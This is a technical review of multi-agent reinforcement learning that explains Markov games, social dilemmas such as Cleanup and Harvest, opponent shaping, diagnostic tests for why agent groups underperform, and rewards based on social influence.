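# How agents influence one another in multi-agent reinforcement learning

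## Agents that learn in a shared world, and the routes by which they affect each other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, so each agent's rewards also depend on what the others do, and the others are usually learning too.

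*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field by how the agents' rewards relate. In cooperative problems, all agents share one reward. In competitive problems, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive problems, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly align and partly conflict. Influence matters most in mixed-motive problems, because an agent can gain by changing what another does, whether or not the other also gains. Many papers call the other agents "opponents" even when they are friendly; "co-player" doesn't imply hostility.

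### The game and the learning rule

The usual formal model is the partially observed Markov game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it for $N$ agents. At every step the environment is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ sees only an observation $o^i$, which in their experiments is a window of 15 by 15 cells around the agent. All agents act simultaneously, and their actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$. A transition function $T(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and each agent has its own reward function $r^i(s,\mathbf{a})$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Since $T$ and $r^i$ both take the joint action as input, each agent's future and reward depend on the other agents' actions as well as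 its own.

An agent's policy, $\pi^i(a^i\mid h^i;\theta^i)$, gives the probability of each action given $h^i$, the history of what the agent has observed. The policy's adjustable parameters, $\theta^i$, are usually the weights of a neural network. Some work cuts $h^i$ down to the latest observation, which limits how the agent can respond to past behavior. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that an agent can reciprocate earlier cooperation only if its policy has some record of it.

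The return from step $t$ onwards is the discounted sum of rewards, $G^i_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r^i_{t+k}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.96$, a common choice for the games below, a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as one received now. The advantage compares one action with the agent's average. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as $A^i=Q^i-V^i$, where $V^i$ is the return agent $i$ can expect from a state under everyone's present policies, and $Q^i$ is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action first. Both values depend on the co-players' current policies, so a good action can become a bad one if those policies change.

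Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into learning. After a batch of play, agent $i$ moves its parameters by

$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i+\delta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid h^i_t;\theta^i)\,A^i_t\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the episodes played. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the advantage $A^i_t$ sets the sign and size of the move. Suppose an agent usually earns a return of 5 from some situation but once earns 3 after cleaning a river. The advantage of cleaning is then −2, and the update makes cleaning less likely. Agents do not know their true advantages, so they estimate them, typically as the return they got minus the return predicted by a second network, the critic.

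### What a naive learner leaves out

When two agents play with parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, agent 1's expected return is $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls agent 1 a naive learner if it climbs the gradient of $V^1$ in $\theta^1$ while treating $\theta^2$ as fixed. But $\theta^2$ changes as agent 2 learns, and how it changes depends on $\theta^1$, because agent 1's actions are part of the experience agent 2 learns from. An agent that expects its co-player to change can prepare for the change. If it also accounts for its own influence on that change, it can try to steer it.

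The effect on an agent's world can be written down. If the co-players act on their current observations, agent $i$ faces the transition probabilities

$$P^i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}T(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j\mid o^j;\theta^j),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The physics $T$ never changes, yet $P^i$ changes whenever a co-player updates $\theta^j$. This is non-stationarity, and it removes the assumption on which single-agent convergence proofs rest. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, also call it the moving-target problem and order the known responses by sophistication. An algorithm can ignore the co-players' changes, forget old data, prepare for a given set of co-player types, learn a model of each co-player, or assume that co-players are modelling it in return.

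A naive learner, which ignores the problem, needs no information about other agents, and the computation it needs does not grow with the number of joint actions, which is 32,768 for five agents with eight actions each. The main alternative is centralised training, in which the learning algorithm uses the observations and actions of all agents during training, though each agent later acts only on its own observations. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat this combination as a research area of its own. Centralised training requires someone with access to every agent. In decentralised training, each agent learns from what it can observe itself, which is more realistic when the agents belong to different owners.

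Even if the agents' policies stop changing, the outcome may be poor. A best response is a policy that earns an agent at least as much as any other would, given what its co-players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, that are best responses to one another, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Mixed-motive games often have many equilibria, some of them poor for everyone.

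### Four games that recur in the literature

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do. To test whether a game with many players is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones. An agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates while the others defect. Agents must also be tempted to defect, through greed (defecting brings more reward when most others cooperate) or fear (defecting brings more reward when most others defect).

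The prisoner's dilemma has both temptations. Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. In the version used by Foerster and colleagues, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. The iterated game repeats the round indefinitely, so players can react to earlier rounds. The strategy of a player that remembers only the previous round consists of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes.

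Tit-for-tat is the best-known such strategy. It cooperates at first and then copies the co-player's last move. Defecting forever against it yields 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while steady cooperation yields $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.96$, cooperation earns −25 and defection earns −48. The sources disagree on whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that they are not, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat earn the same against tit-for-tat, so both are best responses when $\gamma$ is high enough, and Foerster and colleagues are right to count the pair as a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, and naive learners mostly end up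 there.

In the Coin Game, cooperation takes a sequence of moves rather than a single choice. A red and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Selfish agents take coins of both colours. Each then gains 1 per coin it collects and loses 2 on about half of the coins the other collects, which comes to zero on average. Cooperative agents take only coins of their own colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained both kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid. Agents that each maximised their own reward learned to take every coin and averaged 2 points a game when paired with each other. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards took only their own colour and averaged 68. When paired with a selfish agent, a cooperative agent scored 58 points less than a selfish agent did.

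Cleanup and Harvest are for larger groups, five agents in Hughes and colleagues' version, and give a reward of 1 for each apple eaten. In Cleanup, the apples grow in an orchard whose water supply fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each episode starts with so much waste that none grow. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, which gives them no reward. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that because the beam has a short range, an agent has to leave the orchard to clean. A selfish agent stays among the apples and waits for another to go, but if all the agents wait, they all get zero. The successful groups in Hughes and colleagues' experiments had two steady cleaners out of five, so cooperation does not require everyone to clean.

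In Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells. The probability per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot with three neighbouring apples therefore waits 20 steps on average, and a spot with one neighbour waits 200, in an episode of 1,000 steps. Selfish agents eat every apple in a patch, so nothing grows back there, while cooperative agents pick where apples are dense and leave the last few uneaten.

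Agents have different reasons to defect in the two games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what cooperators and defectors earn in groups of varying composition, using *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these environments. In Cleanup they found greed, because a free-rider profits once enough others clean (at least three, in their version). In Harvest they found fear, because on the open map a single defector that takes the last apple of a patch severely harms everyone, and an agent surrounded by such defectors loses by holding back. A mechanism that works in one game may therefore fail in the other. Comparing results between papers also requires care, because the "plain" game in some of them already includes a means of punishment. Hughes and colleagues give every agent in both games a fining beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, whereas an earlier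 version of Harvest had a beam that put the target out of play for a while.

### What one agent can change in another

The mechanisms for influence differ in what they change about the co-player. In the formal model, they can change the history $h^j$ that the co-player's policy takes as input, the update to its parameters $\theta^j$, its reward $r^j$, or the set of actions available to it.

The least intrusive way for one agent to influence another is to change what it observes. An agent can do this by sending a message, if the environment has a channel for it, or by acting where the other can see. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example without messages. It placed eight current language models in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, in teams of five copies of one model. The agents kept notes and could see one another's actions, but could not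 talk or see each other's scores. Over five rounds on the same map, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents for nearly every model. One agent noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". In a mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even though it saw that another agent never did, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped restraining its harvesting once it saw the others strip the patches.

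So seeing others cooperate can lead agents to free-ride, and seeing others act greedily can lead them to do the same. The evidence is only suggestive, because each model played three sampled configurations per game and there was no comparison group in which agents could not see who was cleaning. The notes record the reasons the models gave, which may not be what caused their actions.

An agent can also influence how a co-player learns by behaving in a way that changes the direction of the co-player's policy gradient. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this with a fixed teacher in the Coin Game. The teacher plays a version of tit-for-tat. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play, and when the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained. A new learner trained against this teacher learned to cooperate, because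 taking the other player's coins had a negative advantage. Learners trained against an unconditional cooperator or a purely selfish agent learned to take those coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not reproduce the result in a modified game of Pong because training was unstable.

In opponent shaping, such steering is the agent's own learning objective. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the agent assumes the other players learn, instead of assuming a stationary environment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, divide the methods into two families. Methods in the first family differentiate through an update rule that the co-player is assumed to follow. Those in the second treat many of the co-player's updates as one long game and learn by trial and error how to steer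 them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that shaping also works between language-model agents.

Observing and learning overlap, because a policy that reads a long history can adapt within an episode while its parameters stay the same. Weis and colleagues found that such agents behave like learners on a fast timescale, and that a co-player can exploit this adaptation. Checking whether the co-player's weights are frozen is therefore not enough to judge a mechanism.

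Influence through reward is more direct. The fining beam subtracts 50 from the target's reward, the value of fifty apples, regardless of what else the target is doing. Other mechanisms let agents give reward to each other, or let a planner give reward to all of them. The co-player doesn't need to understand the intention behind the change, because its learning rule will respond to the new reward. But it must connect the fine with the action that led to it, so timing matters.

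Finally, an agent can change what a co-player is able or obliged to do. It can physically exclude the co-player. For example, in one SocialJax version of Harvest, agents can guard the entrance of a room full of apples and zap intruders back to a starting point. Agents can also make agreements. Under a contract, they agree in advance that reward will move between them depending on what they do. An agent may also let a mediator, a third party, choose its actions on terms it knows beforehand. Contracts overlap with payments, but a contract still binds an agent that later wants to leave it, whereas a payer can decide each time whether to make a payment.

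| Route | What changes for co-player $j$ | Example in the test games | Typical mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | its history $h^j$ | it sees that somebody is already cleaning | messages, visible actions |
| Learning | the update to $\theta^j$ | taking the other's coins stops paying, so it unlearns it | opponent shaping |
| Reward | its reward $r^j$ | a fine of 50 | payments and penalties |
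| Options | its available actions, or who chooses them | guards keep it out of an orchard | contracts, mediators |
| None (shared reward) | the state $s$, and the common reward with it | more apples grow for the whole team | team training |

A learned model of the co-player lets an agent use these routes deliberately, though it is not itself a route. In the simplest form, the agent fits a policy network to the co-player's past moves, choosing the parameters that make those moves most probable. Foerster and colleagues do this when an agent cannot see its co-player's true parameters. The agent can then use the model to estimate, before acting, how a message, a fine or an offer would change the co-player's next move. An agent without such a model can still influence its co-player, as the fixed teacher did, but its designer has to work out the effect beforehand.

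Agents in a shared world also affect each other's rewards without changing each other's behavior. An agent that cleans the river makes apples grow for everyone. If all agents receive one common reward, its cleaning raises their reward too, even if no co-player notices or acts differently. Designers often use this deliberately by replacing individual rewards with the team's total, which removes selfish incentives from the problem.

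Sharing rewards can raise returns substantially. In the SocialJax experiments, Guo and colleagues report that replacing individual rewards with a common reward raised mean returns from 39 to 164 in the Coin Game, from 67 to 420 in open Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. The drawback is that agents can't tell from a common reward whose action earned it, and an agent can collect it while doing nothing. The best result in Cleanup, 1,780, came from a partial exchange in which an agent valued a co-player's reward at half the value of its own. Returns there varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 340), but the improvement over the common reward is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

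Sharing rewards also requires authority over what every agent is trained to maximise, which nobody has when the agents belong to different parties. The four routes are for those cases. The SocialJax figures are still useful for comparison. Naive learners score zero in Cleanup, so almost any mechanism will look good beside them, while matching the best reward-sharing result is a much harder test.

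## Finding out what the agents lack

Returns alone don't show why a group of agents earns less than it could. The agents may lack information, because one observes something that another needs. They may lack a shared interest, because the action that would help the group lowers the reward of the agent that takes it. They may lack trust, if each would gain from joint cooperation but lose by cooperating alone. Or the learning signal may be too weak for them to learn which of their actions earned the reward. It helps to diagnose the failure before building a mechanism, because a message channel won't help agents that already know enough but have no reason to cooperate, and payments won't help an agent that can't observe what it needs to.

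### One example in three versions

Agent A sees a hidden state, which is left or right with equal probability. Agent B can't see it but must choose left or right. In version 1, both agents get 10 if B's choice matches the state and nothing otherwise. Without a message, B has to guess, so each agent earns 5 on average. If A sends one bit telling B the state, each earns 10, so A has every reason to send it truthfully.

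In version 2, B still gets 10 for a match, but A gets 10 for a mismatch. The total is 10 whatever B does, so no mechanism can raise it. A truthful message would raise B's average from 5 to 10 and lower A's from 5 to 0, so A has no reason to inform B. B can't usefully buy the information either, because B would gain only as much as A would lose.

In version 3, the hidden state no longer matters. B can give up 4 so that A gains 10, or do nothing. A selfish B does nothing and both get 0, and no message changes that. But if A pays B 6 for helping, A is left with 4 and B with 2. Any payment between 4 and 10 makes both better off. But if B has to help first, A gains 6 by not paying afterwards, so B needs either a reason to trust A or an enforced agreement.

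### Let the agents see each other's observations

One way to test whether agents lack information is to retrain them with everyone's observations as input and compare the returns. For a team with a common reward, this gives an upper limit on what messages can achieve. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, a team can do no better than to communicate everything. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) explains that perfect sharing of observations and actions turns the team's problem into one for a single controller.

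If returns rise, a communication channel is worth trying. In version 1, the total return rises from 10 to 20. In version 2, it stays at 10 while A's own return falls to 0, so the test should record each agent's return as well as the total.

An agent may also get the missing information from its own past, which is simpler than adding a communication channel. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 common team scenarios. Memory reliably raised returns in 16 of them. It made no significant difference in Hanabi, a card game built around hidden information, because the standard algorithms failed to use it. A negative result can therefore mean that the algorithm didn't learn to use information that could have helped.

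Tessera and colleagues also looked for a statistical sign that teammates' private information matters. They estimated $I(h^i;a^j\mid h^j)$, which is how much agent $i$'s history reveals about agent $j$'s action beyond what $j$'s own history reveals. The estimate exceeded a baseline from shuffled actions in 26 scenarios. But if agent $j$ chooses its action independently, using only its own history, the true value is zero in every game, so positive estimates must come from compressed histories or estimation error. In version 1, the value is zero when B has no message and guesses. It is still zero when B receives a message, because the message is then part of B's history. Since the value is the same in both cases, the statistic can't replace retraining.

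### Train them on the sum of rewards

If agents do much better when each maximises the group's total reward, their individual interests were limiting their performance. The designer then has to change the rewards or the options, or give the agents a way to reciprocate. In version 3, B helps A when trained on the total reward, which rises from 0 to 6.

However, the total can hide one agent's loss. B ends up with −4, so it would refuse this arrangement if it had a choice. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts a game as a social dilemma only if every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Version 3 doesn't meet that condition unless A compensates B.

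A graded form of the test measures how strong the conflict is. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ maximises

$$U_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with selfish agents and raises the share of their rewards they exchange until they switch to collective behavior. The self-interest level is the largest share $s$ of its own reward that each agent can keep while this behavior still occurs. In version 3, B helps if $-4s+10(1-s)>0$, or $s<5/7$, so the agents have to exchange more than 2/7 (about 29%) of their rewards.

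How much agents need to value one another's rewards varies widely between games. In the SocialJax experiments, Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest exchange of rewards that reached 95% of the best return. In a mining game where gold takes several agents to extract, agents only needed to value a co-player's reward at a quarter of their own. In Gift Refinement, where tokens grow in value when one agent gives them to another, only a fully common reward sufficed. Returns there were 105 with individual rewards, 342 when agents valued others' rewards at three quarters of their own, and 505 with a common reward.

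If summing the rewards doesn't help, the agents may still have conflicting interests, because a common reward makes it harder to tell what each agent contributed. Intermediate values of $s$ are worth trying before ruling out a conflict.

### Pit the cooperators against selfish agents

Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards learn to cooperate with each other, but they may do badly with other agents. A researcher can test this by mixing them with agents trained on their own rewards and plotting what each kind earns against the number of co-players that cooperate. If the cooperators earn at least as much as the selfish agents, they need no further protection. If they earn less only when others defect, the agents lack trust, and a mediator or a strategy of reciprocating may be enough. If selfish agents earn more even when everyone else cooperates, cooperation needs an added reward, a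 penalty or a credible threat.

Researchers can give language models instructions instead of training them. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to look after themselves. Both games in the study met the conditions for a social dilemma.

The result depends on how well the selfish agents play. In the Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that an agent paired with a cooperator earned 41 points more by being selfish. In SocialJax's version, Guo and colleagues found that an agent in the same position earned more by cooperating. But an agent that responds optimally to a cooperator must earn at least as much as it would by cooperating, because it could choose to cooperate. The selfish agents in SocialJax had trained with other selfish agents, and evidently played badly against cooperators. Before concluding that agents lack only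 trust, a designer should train a new selfish agent against cooperators whose policies are held fixed. When Lerer and Peysakhovich did this, the new agent learned to exploit the cooperators.

Without any change to the rewards, two agents using their version of tit-for-tat averaged 63 points each, almost as much as two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, a tit-for-tat agent scored only 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator lost much more. A tit-for-tat agent's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by being selfish.

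### Agents that cannot be retrained

A designer who can't retrain the agents can automate one half of an interaction and see whether the other half still fails. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried this with eight language models from 2025 in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of the same model each had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and the instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple scripted policy. When software answered all the requests, o3 reached 95%, which showed that it could ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%.

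A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. But the best remedy did not always match the diagnosis. GPT-5-mini also failed mainly at sharing, yet step-by-step instructions raised its output by 99%, while the bonus raised it by only 75%. Automation can also alter the behavior under test. Working unaided, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached half the scripted policy's output. When software made the requests, its output fell to 17% of the scripted policy's, which is hard to explain by unwillingness alone.

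### Hidden gifts: a failure of the learning signal

Sometimes agents have aligned interests and observe enough to succeed, but still don't learn to. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) gives a small example called the Manitokan task. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, each seeing only the nine cells around it. Each has a locked door and gets a reward for opening it. If both doors open, both agents get a further, larger reward. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must then drop it for the other, and loses nothing by doing so. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there, which makes the drop a "hidden gift".

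Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, all with recurrent memory, and every one opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which learn a joint value for the whole team, stopped dropping the key altogether, as did MAVEN, which explores more systematically. The performance of COMA, which estimates each agent's contribution from what would have happened had it acted differently, also collapsed. MAPPO, a policy-gradient method whose critic sees all agents' observations, learned to open individual doors but almost never to pass on the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't solve the problem for any of the methods tried.

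Adding the agent's own last action to its input let plain policy-gradient agents succeed far more often than chance, though unreliably. The more elaborate methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest that an agent needs a record of having dropped the key to connect the drop with the later reward. Shuffling a record of eight past actions reduced success almost to zero, so the order of events matters too. The need for a record doesn't fully explain the improvement, since an agent with memory could already have inferred the drop from the signal that it no longer held the key. But the recipient still couldn't see the gift, so hiding it from the recipient can't be what made the task impossible.

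They then changed the rewards of the agents that already received their last action:

- A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made the agents learn to cooperate faster.
- A penalty for every step spent holding the key after opening the door led them to avoid the key altogether.
- Small random rewards scattered around the normal ones severely reduced success.
- With only the individual rewards, joint success disappeared. With only the collective reward, it survived but was much rarer.

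Aligned rewards were therefore not enough, and some plausible additions made matters worse. Malenfant and Richards did not try the bonus on agents without the action record, so we don't know whether a well-aimed reward could have made up for the missing record. The bonus is still useful for diagnosis, because if rewarding one suspected step raises the group's return, the agents were probably failing to learn the value of that step.

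A change to the learning rule, called "self-correction", made success more reliable. It adds a second-derivative term for the collective part of an agent's return, scaled by $1/\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^i]$ at the final step. The derivation is shaky because it assumes this expectation is never zero, which is false for a policy that is certain of its action. But in the experiments, agents with the correction had the most stable success rate. Two versions of LOLA, the opponent-shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, reached a similar median success rate but varied more. Unlike LOLA, self-correction doesn't need the co-player's policy, only the agent's own and a way to separate collective from individual reward.

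### What each mechanism demands

| Mechanism | Access to parameters | Access to rewards | Power to transfer reward | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the sum of rewards | Control of every agent's training | Everyone's | No | None |
| Reward for influence | Co-player's policy, or a model of it | Own | No | None |
| Jointly trained message channel | Everyone's, during training | The common reward | No | None |
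| Cheap talk | None | Own | No | None |
| Model of a co-player | None, if its actions are visible | None | No | None |
| Shaping through a known learning step | Co-player's parameters and learning rule, or models of them | Own and co-player's | No | None |
| Shaping by trial and error | None, but repeated play with a co-player that adapts | Own | No | None |
| Payments and penalties | None for fixed amounts; a model of the co-player's learning for some learned incentives | Own | Yes | Transfers must take effect |
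| Contract | None | Enough to carry out the agreed transfers | Yes | Binding terms and a way to verify conduct |
| Mediator | None, but control of the actions agents hand over | Enough to choose good terms | No | Mediator must keep to its announced terms |

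## Measuring influence and rewarding agents for having it

An agent influences a co-player if the co-player would have behaved differently had the agent acted differently. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues measured this difference and rewarded agents for making it large. Such a reward is called intrinsic because the designer adds it to the reward from the environment. Jaques and colleagues expected agents that affect one another's actions to become better coordinated, even if no agent can see another's rewards.

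### From counterfactual actions to a reward

Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a^i$, and co-player $j$ sees it before choosing its own action. Let $z$ stand for everything else that $j$'s choice depends on, which is its observation and the memory held in its network. The influence of $a^i$ on $j$ takes three steps to compute:

1. Read off the probabilities of $j$'s actions given what $i$ did, $p(a^j\mid a^i,z)$.
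2. Replace $a^i$ with each action $\tilde a^i$ that $i$ could have taken, keep $z$ fixed, and average $j$'s responses, weighting each by how likely $i$ was to take that action: $p(a^j\mid z)=\sum_{\tilde a^i}p(a^j\mid\tilde a^i,z)\,p(\tilde a^i\mid z)$.
3. Measure how far the actual response is from the average one.

The usual measure for the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

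The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when $p$ gives high probability to outcomes that $q$ makes unlikely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Agent $i$'s influence reward $c^i$ is the sum of these divergences over all its co-players. The agent learns from $r^i=\alpha e^i+\beta c^i$, where $e^i$ is its reward from the environment and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

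Keeping $z$ fixed avoids mistaking correlated movements for influence. For example, two agents that both walk towards a new apple move alike without affecting each other.

Suppose a co-player approaches with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.1 if it stays. If the influencer moves half the time, the average probability of approaching is 0.5. Moving then earns $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.37$ nats, and staying earns the same. If the influencer moves only a tenth of the time, the average probability of approaching is 0.18. Moving then earns 1.24 nats, because it brings about a response that was otherwise unlikely, while staying earns 0.03. The average reward falls to 0.15.

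Moving gives a higher reward than staying, so the influencer learns to move more often, until it moves half the time and both actions give 0.37. This is also the highest average reward it can reach. The reward therefore favours an even mix of the two actions, whether or not that mix helps with the task. The reward would be the same if the co-player fled instead of approaching.

The average reward equals a standard quantity, the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reveals about the other:

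$$I(A^i;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^i,a^j}p(a^i,a^j\mid z)\ln\frac{p(a^i,a^j\mid z)}{p(a^i\mid z)\,p(a^j\mid z)}.$$

To see why, write the joint probability as $p(a^i\mid z)\,p(a^j\mid a^i,z)$. The factor $p(a^i\mid z)$ cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

$$I(A^i;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^i}p(a^i\mid z)\,D_{KL}\big[p(a^j\mid a^i,z)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the influence reward averaged over the actions the agent actually takes, but only if the second step weights the counterfactual actions by the agent's own policy. With equal weights, the influencer that moves a tenth of the time would earn 0.37 for either action, although the mutual information is 0.15.

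Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for the divergence for each action rather than for the mutual information, because this makes it easier for the agent to learn which of its actions had an effect. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two distributions and found that the choice of measure mattered little.

### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest and let them use the fining beam. Each agent had its own network with memory and learned from images of its surroundings using A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. For each variant, they ran a random search over training settings and reported results for the best setting over five random seeds. They used a curriculum that gradually raised the weight on influence over as many as 350 million steps, which sometimes delayed the improvement.

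In the first experiment, only some agents were influencers. They acted first and the others saw their actions, so no two agents' actions depended on each other. The training program computed influence directly from the co-players' policies. The baselines were plain A3C agents and agents that saw everyone's actions but got no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more in both games. The best setting had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the agents that responded to the influencer also got the influence reward, so the gain there did not come from rewarding the influencer alone.

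In one high-scoring run of Cleanup, the influencer developed a kind of signal, although the experiment gave the agents no communication channel. It moved only when going for an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents kept wandering. A co-player that saw it move could therefore infer that an apple had appeared outside the co-player's view. When it stayed away from the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

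The second experiment added a communication channel. At each step, every agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. A separate output of the network, the message head, chose the symbol and was trained with the influence reward, now computed from counterfactual symbols instead of counterfactual actions. The part of the network that chose physical actions learned only from the environment's reward. In the baseline, the message head also learned only from that reward. Agents rewarded for influential messages learned faster and collected more reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the message head did best with no environmental reward ($\alpha=0$), so it learned which symbols to send only from their effect on listeners. In Harvest, the best setting kept the environmental reward at full weight.

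In the third experiment, each agent learned to predict its co-players' next actions and used the predictions to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needed access to their policies. Because influence was measured one step later, every agent could influence every other. Agents were rewarded only for influencing co-players they could see, since predictions about the others were less reliable. This restriction may have encouraged them to stay close together. Baseline agents that learned the same predictions without the influence reward did better than plain A3C, and agents with the reward did better still.

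| Final collective reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat plain A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity aversion, introduced by Hughes and colleagues, lowers an agent's reward when it earns much more or less than the others. This requires agents to see one another's rewards, which the influence reward does not. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on the group's reward together with their own. This raised the group's total reward, but in every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent had a return of zero or less.

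Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because an idle agent leaves more for the rest and inflates the total score. When they weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it, the influence agents still scored higher. But the gains may depend on careful tuning. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a different policy-gradient method, PPO, in the same two games without tuning it, and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) also criticises many rewards based on mutual information as "brittle to tune" or short-sighted.

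### Whether influence helps the co-player

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions may influence another agent in a non-cooperative way. For example, an agent can change a co-player's behavior by blocking its path or fining it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward for influence is the same whether the influence benefits the influencer, the co-player or neither.

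A small test by Jaques and colleagues shows that the influence reward works, but not that it favors helping. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either release it or eat apples. A plain A3C agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box was the action that most changed the trapped agent's behavior, and it happened to help. If the agent could have driven its co-player away from the apples, it might have earned the reward that way instead.

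Jaques and colleagues argue that messages don't have this problem. A listener can ignore messages and learns its actions only from the environment's reward, so it should respond to a message only if doing so helps it earn more. Some of their evidence fits this argument. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But agents that learned well for other reasons may both earn more and make better use of messages. Scrambling the messages to a trained listener and measuring the change in its return would be a more direct test.

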